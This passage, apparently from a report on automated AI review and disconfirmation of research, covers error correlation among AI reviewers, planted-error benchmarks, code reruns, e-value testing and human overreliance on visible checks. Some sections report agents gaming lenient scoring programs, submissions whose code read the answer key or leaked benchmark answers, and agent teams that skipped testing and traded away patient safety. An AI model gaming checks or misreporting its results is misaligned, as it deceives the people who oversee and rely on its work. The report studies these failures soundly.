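The formula uses the correlation between reviewers' errors, not between their verdicts. Two perfect reviewers always agree because both are always right, and reviewers who decide by coin toss are independent but useless. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that agreement alone reveals little. In its hypothetical example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers for acceptance. If the reviewers' errors may be dependent, the pattern of nominations is consistent with experts accepting all 200 or none of them.

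Checking the nominations also helps estimate how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed. Suppose experts accept 120 of the 200. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone found 30, reviewer 2 alone found 30, and both found 6. Reviewer 2 therefore found 36 of these papers, and reviewer 1 found 6 of those 36, or one in six. If reviewer 1 also found one in six of the acceptable papers that both other reviewers missed, there were 180 of those, and all three reviewers missed 150. Together they found 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%, and a smaller share if they tend to find the same papers. A pipeline could use the same arithmetic to estimate how many flaws its critics have missed, after checking that the flaws they reported are real.

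Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

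Unanimity was still evidence that the panel was right. The panel was unanimous on about 40% of the pairs it got right and 10% of those it got wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 4. But it was barely more accurate than its best member (72.0% compared with 71.8%), and on two other sets of sentences it was less accurate. A developer would need some known answers to find out which member is best.

### Eight models and 1,404 submissions

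The test closest to research review is a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, released on 3 December 2026 and described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). They had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 past submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. The panel's ratings agreed with those of independent human reviewers about as well as the combined ratings of 2.4 to 3 people would. This figure differs from the effective number in the formula, which depends on the correlation between errors, but both imply that eight AI reviews are worth far fewer than eight separate opinions.

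Wei and colleagues also let the models read each other's reviews. The models' ratings moved closer together but came no closer to the human ones. Judged only by agreement, the discussion would have looked like a success. In another experiment, nine AI decision-makers read each paper's reviews and chose whether to accept it. All nine opposed the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when the reviews came from AI, compared with 5.8% when they came from people. For one paper that a conference had rejected, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection after reading the human ones.

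Agreement with human reviewers is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a conference can reject a sound paper and a weakness that a human reviewer noted may not be real. Wei and colleagues' main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for problems that only the AI reviewers found. The percentages are not evidence that people would do better, since a second group of human reviewers would also miss many of the first group's points. In *CMU Paper Reviewer* (2026), a panel of three AI reviewers covered only about half of the specific human criticisms, but human reviewers overlapped with one another much less than the AI reviewers did. The AI reviewers' individual points were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the lowest-rated human reviewers and 92% for the top-rated ones.

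How closely an AI judge agrees with people also depends on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one AI judge's ratings of summaries with two groups' ratings of the same texts, and found a correlation of 0.55 with experts and 0.04 with online crowdworkers. Pooling the ratings of people who disagree can hide such differences. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that AI judges often seemed to match or surpass people when compared with a single pooled human label.

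King and Worthington found that AI reviews were better than expert ones, which suggests that an AI reviewer sometimes disagrees with people because its review is better. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, doubts this evidence because an AI did much of the judging and AI models make similar judgements. Former editors also judged the reviews, but they did not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Li prefers a survey of authors at a large AI conference, who rated AI reviews above human ones in more categories than the reverse but named weak big-picture judgement as one of the main faults. That fault matters for disconfirmation because a panel can list dozens of correct small points and miss the reason a conclusion fails.

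Planted flaws make it possible to test AI reviewers without relying on human opinion. Hamroun reported how many flaws each of four models found separately. Comparing the number of flaws that all four missed with the number expected if their misses were independent would measure their shared blind spots.

### Different model families and copies of one model

Copies of the same model make a panel with little independence, and debate reduces it further. The correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 within single-model juries, cited in the discussion of repeated checks, would make eight copies equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent reviewers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, the effective number of agents after three turns of debate was 1.07 for each of the three models.

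Panels of models from different families do better, but by less than the number of developers suggests. Eight reviewers with Kohli's average correlation between families, 0.39, would count as 2.1 independent reviewers. Kohli found that pairs of models from the same developer had only a slightly higher correlation, about 0.44, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same-developer figure comes from just two pairs, each made up of two different models rather than copies of one. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli estimated that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models, but the estimate drew on the same people whose majority defined the right answer.

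Models from different families can disagree a lot about research papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave 150 papers to six AI reviewers, whose average ratings ranged from 3.95, a borderline rejection, to 8.43, close to a clear acceptance. The reviewers also ranked the papers differently, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.66, so they differed in more than leniency. Two reviews of the same paper by the same language model differed by only 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, so a second review from the same model mostly repeats the first. Disagreement between models makes a mixed panel more useful only if their rankings contain real information about quality, which the study's ratings alone cannot establish.

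A developer should therefore prefer reviewers from different model families and collect their reviews before they can read one another's. Comparing the panel with its best single model is also useful, since weaker reviewers can outvote that model.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Even agents that could spot an error may leave it for another agent to handle. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and in 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude models. In one task, a single agent or a team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had eight programmers and a manager that divided the work into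 eight parts. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So how a model behaves alone, or in one team, is a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

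In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, to notice the harm, or to try to fix it once they noticed. Across the five models, the single agent's program scored 24 points higher on safety. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, but it had to support every label with a quotation.

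Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether they were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager. Instructing them to consider the safety of the whole system and giving the team a group chat did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. It seems to have made their decisions more cautious in general, which improves a safety score but, like a uniform shift in confidence, does not require finding any errors.

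Srinivasan and colleagues measured how agents traded safety against cost, using the single agent's choice as the benchmark rather than a correct answer. Although they did not test research teams, a pipeline that divides a study among agents has the same weakness. One agent may clean the data correctly and another may run a valid test on it, while neither checks whether the cleaning removed the cases that would have contradicted the conclusion. Separate critics for each stage could approve both steps. The results from Srinivasan and colleagues favour making one disconfirming agent responsible for the whole conclusion, with authority to reopen any earlier stage.

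## Reading a study versus rerunning or testing it

Most of the reviewers described so far, alone or in panels, judged a study by reading it. A pipeline can also rerun the study's code on the saved data, or take a prediction that follows from the study's conclusion and test it on data that wasn't used to reach that conclusion. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model five points more accurate. A text-only reviewer, which reads the paper without running the code or examining the data, can notice that the abstract contradicts the results. A rerun can show that the code gives a gain of only three points. But if the gain depends on a quirk of the test questions, the reviewer may find no fault in the paper and the rerun may reproduce the five-point gain, so only a trial on new questions would expose the problem.

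### What a text-only objection is worth

*A Society of AI Scientists*, published by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in November 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents run a research community for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). Most of the studies trained or probed small language models, so the agents could check results by running code.

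The journal handled 1,408 reviews for under four cents each. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

| | Objection | No objection |
|---|---|---|
| Broken drafts | 11 | 5 |
| Corrected drafts | 10 | 6 |

Half of the 32 drafts were broken, as were 11 of the 21 (52%) that drew the objection, so the objection hardly changed the odds that a draft was broken. A pass was little more informative. Corrected drafts passed 6 times in 16 and broken ones 5 times in 16, a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would raise confidence in a conclusion from 40% to 44%. Sixteen pairs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and the referees may be better than this or unable to tell the versions apart.

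Maier explains that the corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees objected to it. The journal's editor, itself an agent, said the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A pipeline that revises drafts until such a referee is satisfied would therefore reward agents for leaving limitations out.

In a cruder sanity check, Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 configurations of text-only judges on text with its words scrambled, and every one failed. A judge that follows an argument should easily tell a paper from a jumble of the same words.

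That failure weakens one of the study's favourable findings. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous, based partly on scores from two Gemini models. The models read 202 agent studies and a matched set of human preprints, and rated the agents' work about two points higher out of ten for both rigour and calibration of claims. But they saw only text, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one of the 35 laboratories.

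Objections became much more useful once someone tested them. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data deposited with the studies. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees' labels were somewhat informative, since major criticisms were more than twice as likely to overturn the conclusion. But a pipeline that relied on the labels alone would have been wrong about half of the major criticisms and missed almost a quarter of the criticisms that overturned a conclusion.

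Reading the code instead of the paper can achieve some of this without running anything. When the referees stopped during a payment outage, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found that none of the three matched its claims. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

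Rerunning a study can also raise concerns that reading it would not. *Grounded autonomous research* (Huang, 2026) summarises a companion study in which an agent reran the calculations behind 111 computational physics papers. The agent raised substantive concerns about roughly 42% of the papers, and 97.7% of those concerns emerged only when it ran the calculations. The concerns are not confirmed errors, so these figures show how many more concerns an agent raises after running the calculations, but not how often it is right.

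### Planted errors

To estimate a checker's likelihood ratio, a developer needs conclusions known to be right and conclusions known to be wrong, and can create the wrong ones by planting errors. Suppose a developer takes 100 studies with trustworthy conclusions, copies each one, and plants an error in the copy serious enough to overturn the conclusion. The checker then reviews all 200 without being told which ones were altered. If it passes 85 of the originals and 30 of the altered copies, its likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8, and a pass would raise confidence in a conclusion from 40% to 65%.

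Testing a good checker takes many planted errors, because its ratio depends on how rarely it misses one. A checker that catches 30 out of 30 could still miss 9.5% of errors, since a checker with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching 30 in a row.

The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, which has 357 planted errors, comes close to this design. They made four copies of each paper, left one clean, and planted one error of each type (citation, numerical, mathematical and general) in nearly all the others. A citation error could be a slightly misquoted value, a method credited to the wrong source, or a cited conclusion that had been reversed.

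The choice of model made the largest difference. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors in the machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Detailed instructions raised these figures to 81%, 72% and 51%. The same instructions had barely helped GPT-5.5 on the astrophysics papers, so a prompt that does not help in one field may help in another.

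The benchmark also shows what a reviewer gains from running code and looking things up. The table compares three reviewers with the same detailed instructions. The first is a single call to Claude Opus 4.7. The second is the same model in Claude Code, where it could run programs and download papers. The third is Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, which must check numbers and equations by computation and read the cited papers. Each cell gives the percentage of errors found in astrophysics, then in machine learning.

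| | Claude, reading only | Claude with tools | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 21 / 58 | 27 / 60 | 47 / 53 |
| Numerical errors | 79 / 84 | 91 / 87 | 80 / 91 |
| Mathematical errors | 55 / 78 | 71 / 71 | 74 / 78 |
| General errors | 58 / 69 | 56 / 76 | 82 / 84 |
| All errors | 53 / 72 | 61 / 73 | 71 / 77 |

In astrophysics, tools helped Claude with numbers and equations, which it checked by writing 21 Python scripts. They did not help with general errors, which a script can seldom test. Claude could have downloaded the cited papers at any time but never did. Skepthical was required to download them, and its detection rate for citation errors was 20 percentage points higher. In machine learning, Skepthical's advantage disappeared, probably because the models already knew that literature well enough to spot a false citation from memory.

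Skepthical's lead is not entirely due to its tools. It also combines models from three developers. GPT-5.5, given a concise version of the instructions, found 69% of the astrophysics errors just by reading, nearly as many as Skepthical.

We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from these results, because that requires the share of clean papers that drew a false objection. The benchmark's false-positive rate is instead the share of a reviewer's objections to clean papers that judges considered clearly false. This rate can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false objections per paper. On the clean machine-learning papers, the detailed instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9 and its total objections from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%.

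The clean copies are published preprints without planted errors, and they may have faults of their own. Skepthical made 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges rejected only three as clearly false. A pipeline that failed every paper with an objection would probably fail nearly all of them, with or without planted errors. Some objections deserve more trust than others. Across the stronger systems, judges rejected 3% of general objections to the astrophysics papers but 30% of mathematical ones. In machine learning, they rejected 67% of the mathematical objections.

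Language models did most of the judging, and a person checked their decisions about detection for only one paper. A bigger limitation is that only some kinds of fault can be planted. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and doubtful interpretations because such faults rarely have an agreed answer. The alternative is to ask experts, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where 45 scientists judged individual points in human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. On a benchmark built from their criteria, three models scored between 41% and 51% on F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. Experts can assess points about interpretation that nobody could plant, but their judgements aren't known to be correct, so these scores can't give a likelihood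 ratio either.

### Results that reproduce and are still wrong

A successful rerun shows that a study's code and data give the published numbers. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), an audit of 110 articles, calls this reproducibility and separates it from two stronger properties. A claim is robust if it holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if it holds in new data.

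The audit reproduced 85% of the results, but Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) point out in *AI is writing more research code* that 26 of the 110 articles contained substantive coding errors. The errors included counting observations twice, miscoding who received the treatment under study, and running a different model from the one the article described. At least nine of the articles that reproduced must have had such an error, even if every article that failed to reproduce had one too.

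Robustness was lower than reproducibility. When the auditors made reasonable changes to the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the result of a check depends partly on who carries it out. Likewise, a script in the agents' journal that overturns a headline finding may have exposed an error, or may reflect a different but equally defensible choice.

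The auditors chose articles from journals that require authors to share their data, so the figures are probably better than average. Singh and colleagues, who check research code at the World Bank, say only one in five of the packages they receive reproduces as submitted.

AI agents produce the same kind of hidden error. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of econometric tasks in which letting agents run and revise their code raised the share of correct results from 79% to 97%. In every remaining failure, the code ran without an error message but returned wrong numbers, so running it again would not have revealed the mistake.

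An automated rerun can also flag too much. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language model to 4,452 sets of published code and data, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). If substantive coding errors are as common there as in the audit (24%), at most about 30% of the flagged articles have one. A discrepancy could be as harmless as a rounding difference in an appendix, so someone has to examine each one before it can affect confidence in the article.

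Rerunning a study cannot catch errors of interpretation. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. But Maier reports that of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and a rerun will miss it again. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors from a service that had limited their requests and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The saved files contained those errors, so a rerun would have produced the same graph.

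### From p-values to e-values

A pipeline that tests new predictions can find support for a false hypothesis by chance, because an agent can invent tests faster than any person and keep running them until one succeeds. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. If an agent runs ten independent tests of a false hypothesis and counts any p-value below 0.05 as support, it has a 40% chance of finding support at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

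Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, designed a system called POPPER to keep this risk below a chosen limit. It works as follows:

1. A design agent takes a hypothesis, such as that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of the immune signal interleukin-2 (IL-2), and derives a measurable consequence. It also states the null hypothesis, that the effect is absent. The agent criticises and revises its design, and another language model judges whether the test is relevant.
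2. An execution agent carries out the test, usually by writing code to analyse an existing dataset, and returns a p-value.
3. The system converts the p-value to an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.
4. It multiplies the new e-value by all the earlier ones.
5. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-positive rate the user will tolerate. Otherwise the design agent proposes another test, until the budget runs out.

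The conversion in the third step is

$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, and 0.05 gives 2.2. A p-value of 0.25 gives 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Higher p-values reduce the product, by at most half when *p* is 1. The table follows the ZAP70 example. Huang and colleagues' published running totals fit κ = 0.5 if the test that could not be completed is counted as a p-value of 1.

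| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity correlate with IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

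For a false-positive limit of 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so POPPER would accept the hypothesis after the fourth test.

If the null hypothesis is true, each test is like a bet at fair or unfavourable odds, on which the agent stakes everything it has. An agent that starts with $1 will then have at most $1 on average, however many bets it places and whenever it stops. It cannot reach $20 more than 5% of the time, because those cases alone would bring the average above 0.05 × $20 = $1. The false-positive rate therefore stays at or below 5% whether the agent runs three tests or three hundred.

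The protection makes true hypotheses harder to confirm. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0006 to reach the threshold, and tests with p-values of exactly 0.05 would reach it only after four in a row. Huang and colleagues report that POPPER still detected more true effects than existing methods while controlling false positives. It also matched nine specialists in biostatistics and computational biology at validating hypotheses, in about a tenth of the time.

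Even if POPPER accepts only 5% of false hypotheses, fewer than 95% of the hypotheses it accepts may be true. For example, if it accepts 60% of true hypotheses and one in ten of the hypotheses it receives is true, an accepted hypothesis has a 57% chance of being true.

Despite its name, POPPER is a disconfirming agent only in a loose sense. It tries to refute the null hypothesis, so every refutation counts as support for the original idea. If the tests fail to refute the null hypothesis, POPPER leaves the idea unvalidated and does not conclude that it is false.

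### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on how the agent chooses its tests. Each null hypothesis it tests has to be true whenever the main one is, so if ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2, every test should come out negative except by chance. The second test in the table may break this rule. ZAP70 and many IL-2 pathway genes are active in the same immune cells, so their activity could rise and fall together across tissues only because some tissues contain more of those cells. The agent would then draw a wrong conclusion from a correct p-value. Huang and colleagues say that their safeguards enforce this rule only approximately, and the main safeguard is a language model that checks each proposed test for relevance.

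The agent must also choose each test before seeing the data for that test. If there is no effect, but the agent tries 20 independent tests in every round and reports only the smallest p-value, the e-value averages about 4 instead of 1, and the product of the e-values will usually pass 20 within four rounds. POPPER guards against this by letting the design agent see descriptions of the unused datasets but not their contents.

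However, the guarantee holds only if the data played no part in the agent's training, and several of the datasets in the ZAP70 example are well-known public resources. A language model trained on papers about them could propose tests that it can predict will succeed. Testing on data collected after the model was trained would be much safer.

Each e-value must also be valid given everything the earlier tests revealed. Later tests can depend on earlier results, but the same evidence can't be counted twice. If an agent ran the same test ten times under different descriptions, any p-value below 0.137 would eventually push the product above 20, and the false-positive rate would be 13.7% instead of 5%. Multiplying e-values from overlapping data is the same mistake as multiplying the likelihood ratios of repeated checks by one critic.

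Finally, the p-values have to be correct. Counting observations twice, as some of the audited economics articles did, can produce a tiny p-value when there is no effect, and the e-value calculated from it will also be wrong.

### Comparison with published values

A pipeline can also compare its results with published values. Huang, whose physics pipeline is separate from POPPER, found that agents don't do this unless the pipeline forces them to. In one task, an agent calculated a magnetic property of the compound manganese telluride. Its first answer was 2.44 times the published value and had the opposite sign, but the agent declared high confidence in it because the result had the symmetry that theory requires.

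A review in a fresh session, with instructions to find problems, then turned up the published value. The prompt required a numerical comparison, and the agent lowered its confidence from high to low. It then refined the method until its result was within 10% of the published value. When it repeated the calculation on a finer grid, the result was off by 70%, so it refused to certify the answer as settled.

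Huang also ran the pipeline without the stage that reproduces published results. The agent copied the published value into its notes, then calculated a figure that was too small by a factor of 2.7. No agent compared the two numbers in the four rounds of adversarial review that followed. Each version ran only once, so some of the difference could be luck, but Claude Code also failed to download any cited paper, which fits the same pattern. Access to outside evidence seems to do little unless the pipeline requires agents to use it.

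The published value later proved unreliable as well. Follow-up calculations indicated that it depends on a technical choice in the method and had never stabilized. The agent's agreement to within 10% therefore showed that its result was consistent with the literature, but not that it was accurate. The pipeline had detected some symptoms, such as an unusual sensitivity to that choice, but Huang had designed it to check its own work for errors before questioning the published paper. New research fields often have only one earlier result to compare with, and that result may be wrong.

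### Checks that share a blind spot

Several checks that run code can still all miss the same error. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that chooses an open problem, writes a program to score solutions, and searches for a solution better than the best one known. Because an agent writes the scoring program, the system checks it in three ways. First, software that agents cannot edit runs the program on at least four cases with known answers. An adversarial agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the program accepts. After the search, another agent writes its own checker without seeing the scoring program and uses it to evaluate the winning solution.

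In one of three fully autonomous runs, the audit rejected a task because its supposed record was out of date. But in one run the score rewarded worse solutions, and none of these checks caught the error. This may be because they mainly test whether a solution is valid and whether two programs calculate the same value for it. A solution can pass both tests even when the score is backwards. A fourth check of the same kind would probably have missed the error too.

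Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, relays a similar experience from a protein-design competition. Yue Shen's team had one agent review the others' work. This helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

Ganesan reports that agents also gamed a lenient scoring program on four occasions, usually within a single round. To limit this, the Infinity Machine hides some data from the agents when a task allows it and reports the score on those data. In a search for planets, agents looked for regular dips in the brightness of stars, and the system tested whether each claim predicted dips in later observations that no agent could read. Hiding data prevents agents from fitting their claims to the test data, but it cannot correct a score that rewards the wrong results.

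Tests of this kind are still rare in AI research pipelines. Nine of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined could run the whole cycle of experiment and revision by themselves. Seven of these only reran their own procedures. Only one produced results that underwent an external test within the cycle, and it was built before language-model agents existed. The Infinity Machine's planet search produced one candidate, with a signal about three standard deviations above the noise, and nobody has yet confirmed it.

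## How a visible check affects human reviewers

A person usually decides whether to rely on a pipeline's conclusion, and that person may know that a disconfirming agent has already attacked it. The worry is that this knowledge causes overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. People trust a conclusion more when they see that it has passed a check.
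2. Their trust rises by more than the check justifies.
3. They then examine the conclusion less closely.
4. As a result, more errors get through than if there had been no check.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. For example, people may relax because a check is good and still let fewer errors through in total.

### The break-even catch rate

In the earlier example of 100 conclusions, 60 are wrong and the weak checker lets 36 of the wrong ones through. Suppose a person reviewing all 100 without a checker catches half the errors, which leaves 30. If the same person reviews only the conclusions that passed the checker and still catches half the errors, 18 remain. If the person relaxes and catches only 20%, about 29 remain, slightly fewer than with no checker. Using the checker leaves more errors than not using it only if the person's catch rate falls below about 17%.

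To generalise, write *v* for the share of errors the person catches unaided, *m* for the share the checker lets through, and *c* for the share of those that the person then catches. The share of errors remaining is 1 − *v* without the checker and *m*(1 − *c*) with it, so the checker does net harm when

$$c<1-\frac{1-v}{m}$$

The table gives this break-even catch rate for two reviewers.

| Errors the checker lets through | Reviewer who catches 50% unaided | Reviewer who catches 80% unaided |
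|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 78% |
| 60% (weak checker) | 17% | 67% |
| 30% | No net harm possible | 33% |
| 10% (strict checker) | No net harm possible | No net harm possible |

A checker that misses fewer errors than a person would miss alone cannot do net harm, even if the person stops looking altogether. The risk of net harm is greater with careful reviewers. Someone who catches 80% of errors unaided must still catch at least 67% when reviewing after the weak checker, or the combined result will be worse than that person working alone.

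This calculation assumes that the errors the checker misses are no harder to spot than the rest, which may be too optimistic. Suppose the person would have caught all 24 of the errors that the checker removes. If they stay equally vigilant, they catch only 6 of the remaining 36, or 17%, which leaves 30 errors, the same number as without the checker. Any loss of vigilance would then leave more errors than having no checker at all.

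The checker also discards 4 of the 40 right conclusions. If the person never rejects a right conclusion, 57% of the conclusions they accept unaided are right. To maintain that share when reviewing what the weak checker passes, they have to catch 25% of the errors it misses, rather than 17%.

### Does a passed check raise trust?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, ran the experiment closest to a visible AI check. They gave 162 members of the public answers that an AI had apparently extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted errors in an average of 30% of the answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The third group read in its instructions that "a different AI will check the answer".

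| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. People who saw explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers, and that difference was significant. But they also rejected fewer right answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

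People given explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they trusted the answers more, as the first premise predicts. However, Irons and colleagues point out that causation could run the other way, since people who had accepted more answers may have inferred that the AI producing them was accurate.

A smaller study, *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), suggests the same. Twenty user-experience design practitioners tried a prototype AI tool with added verification features, including one that showed its sources, and trusted it more than existing tools. The prototype differed from those tools in several ways, so the extra trust may not have come from the verification alone.

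A second opinion that agrees with an AI does not seem to have this effect. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with recommendations from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw another person's judgement. When that judgement agreed with the AI, they were no more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only its recommendation. When the two disagreed, they followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

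Even when the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, participants followed its wrong recommendations 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right ones 6 points more often. These effects roughly cancelled out because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same size, a second opinion would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 66% of the time.

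In a further experiment with 516 people, the researchers labeled the same second opinions as coming from either another person or another AI. The stated source did not significantly change how much people relied on the first AI.

These results probably come from people who were hardly reading. Each film review was almost 300 words long, yet the median participant in the first experiment finished all 20 in just under three minutes. People rushing like this may use agreement and disagreement as a shortcut. A researcher deciding whether to build on a finding may behave differently.

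### Whether the extra trust is justified

Irons and colleagues prompted the model in their experiment to justify every answer, right or wrong, so its explanations gave little reason to trust an answer more. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, but the check was still closer to an advocate for the answers than to a disconfirming agent.

People can also trust a genuine checker more than they should. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) tested an automatic fact-checker on articles that use data. The checker agreed with the researchers on nearly all the sound claims, but it recognised only 12 of 29 misleading ones and labelled most of the rest as verified. It let through about the same share of errors as the weak checker in the example. Users trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning, and they often believed its written conclusions while ignoring the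 broken charts that came with them.

People may fail to correct misplaced trust even when they investigate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes two studies in which people evaluated answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, so few participants could answer them unaided.

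In the first study, 192 people stated a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem, and then stated a new probability. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. The odds they gave to its answer typically rose about threefold if they had read the arguments and fivefold if they had not. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant improvement.

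Their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. (These scores probably add up the squared errors for both answers, in which case always saying 50% would score 0.5, not 0.25.) Recchia and colleagues explain that deference helped because the model was usually right. Suppose one person always gives the model's answer an 80% chance and another always gives it 60%. The first gets the better Brier score whenever the model is right more than 70% of the time, even without evaluating any answers. With a less accurate model, the more sceptical person would do better.

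In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time and better tools. Each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate, much like the output of a disconfirming agent. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert.

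In both groups, online research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any of its claims. An AI's argument for a wrong conclusion can contain many true statements, so checking those statements may reassure reviewers without testing the faulty step.

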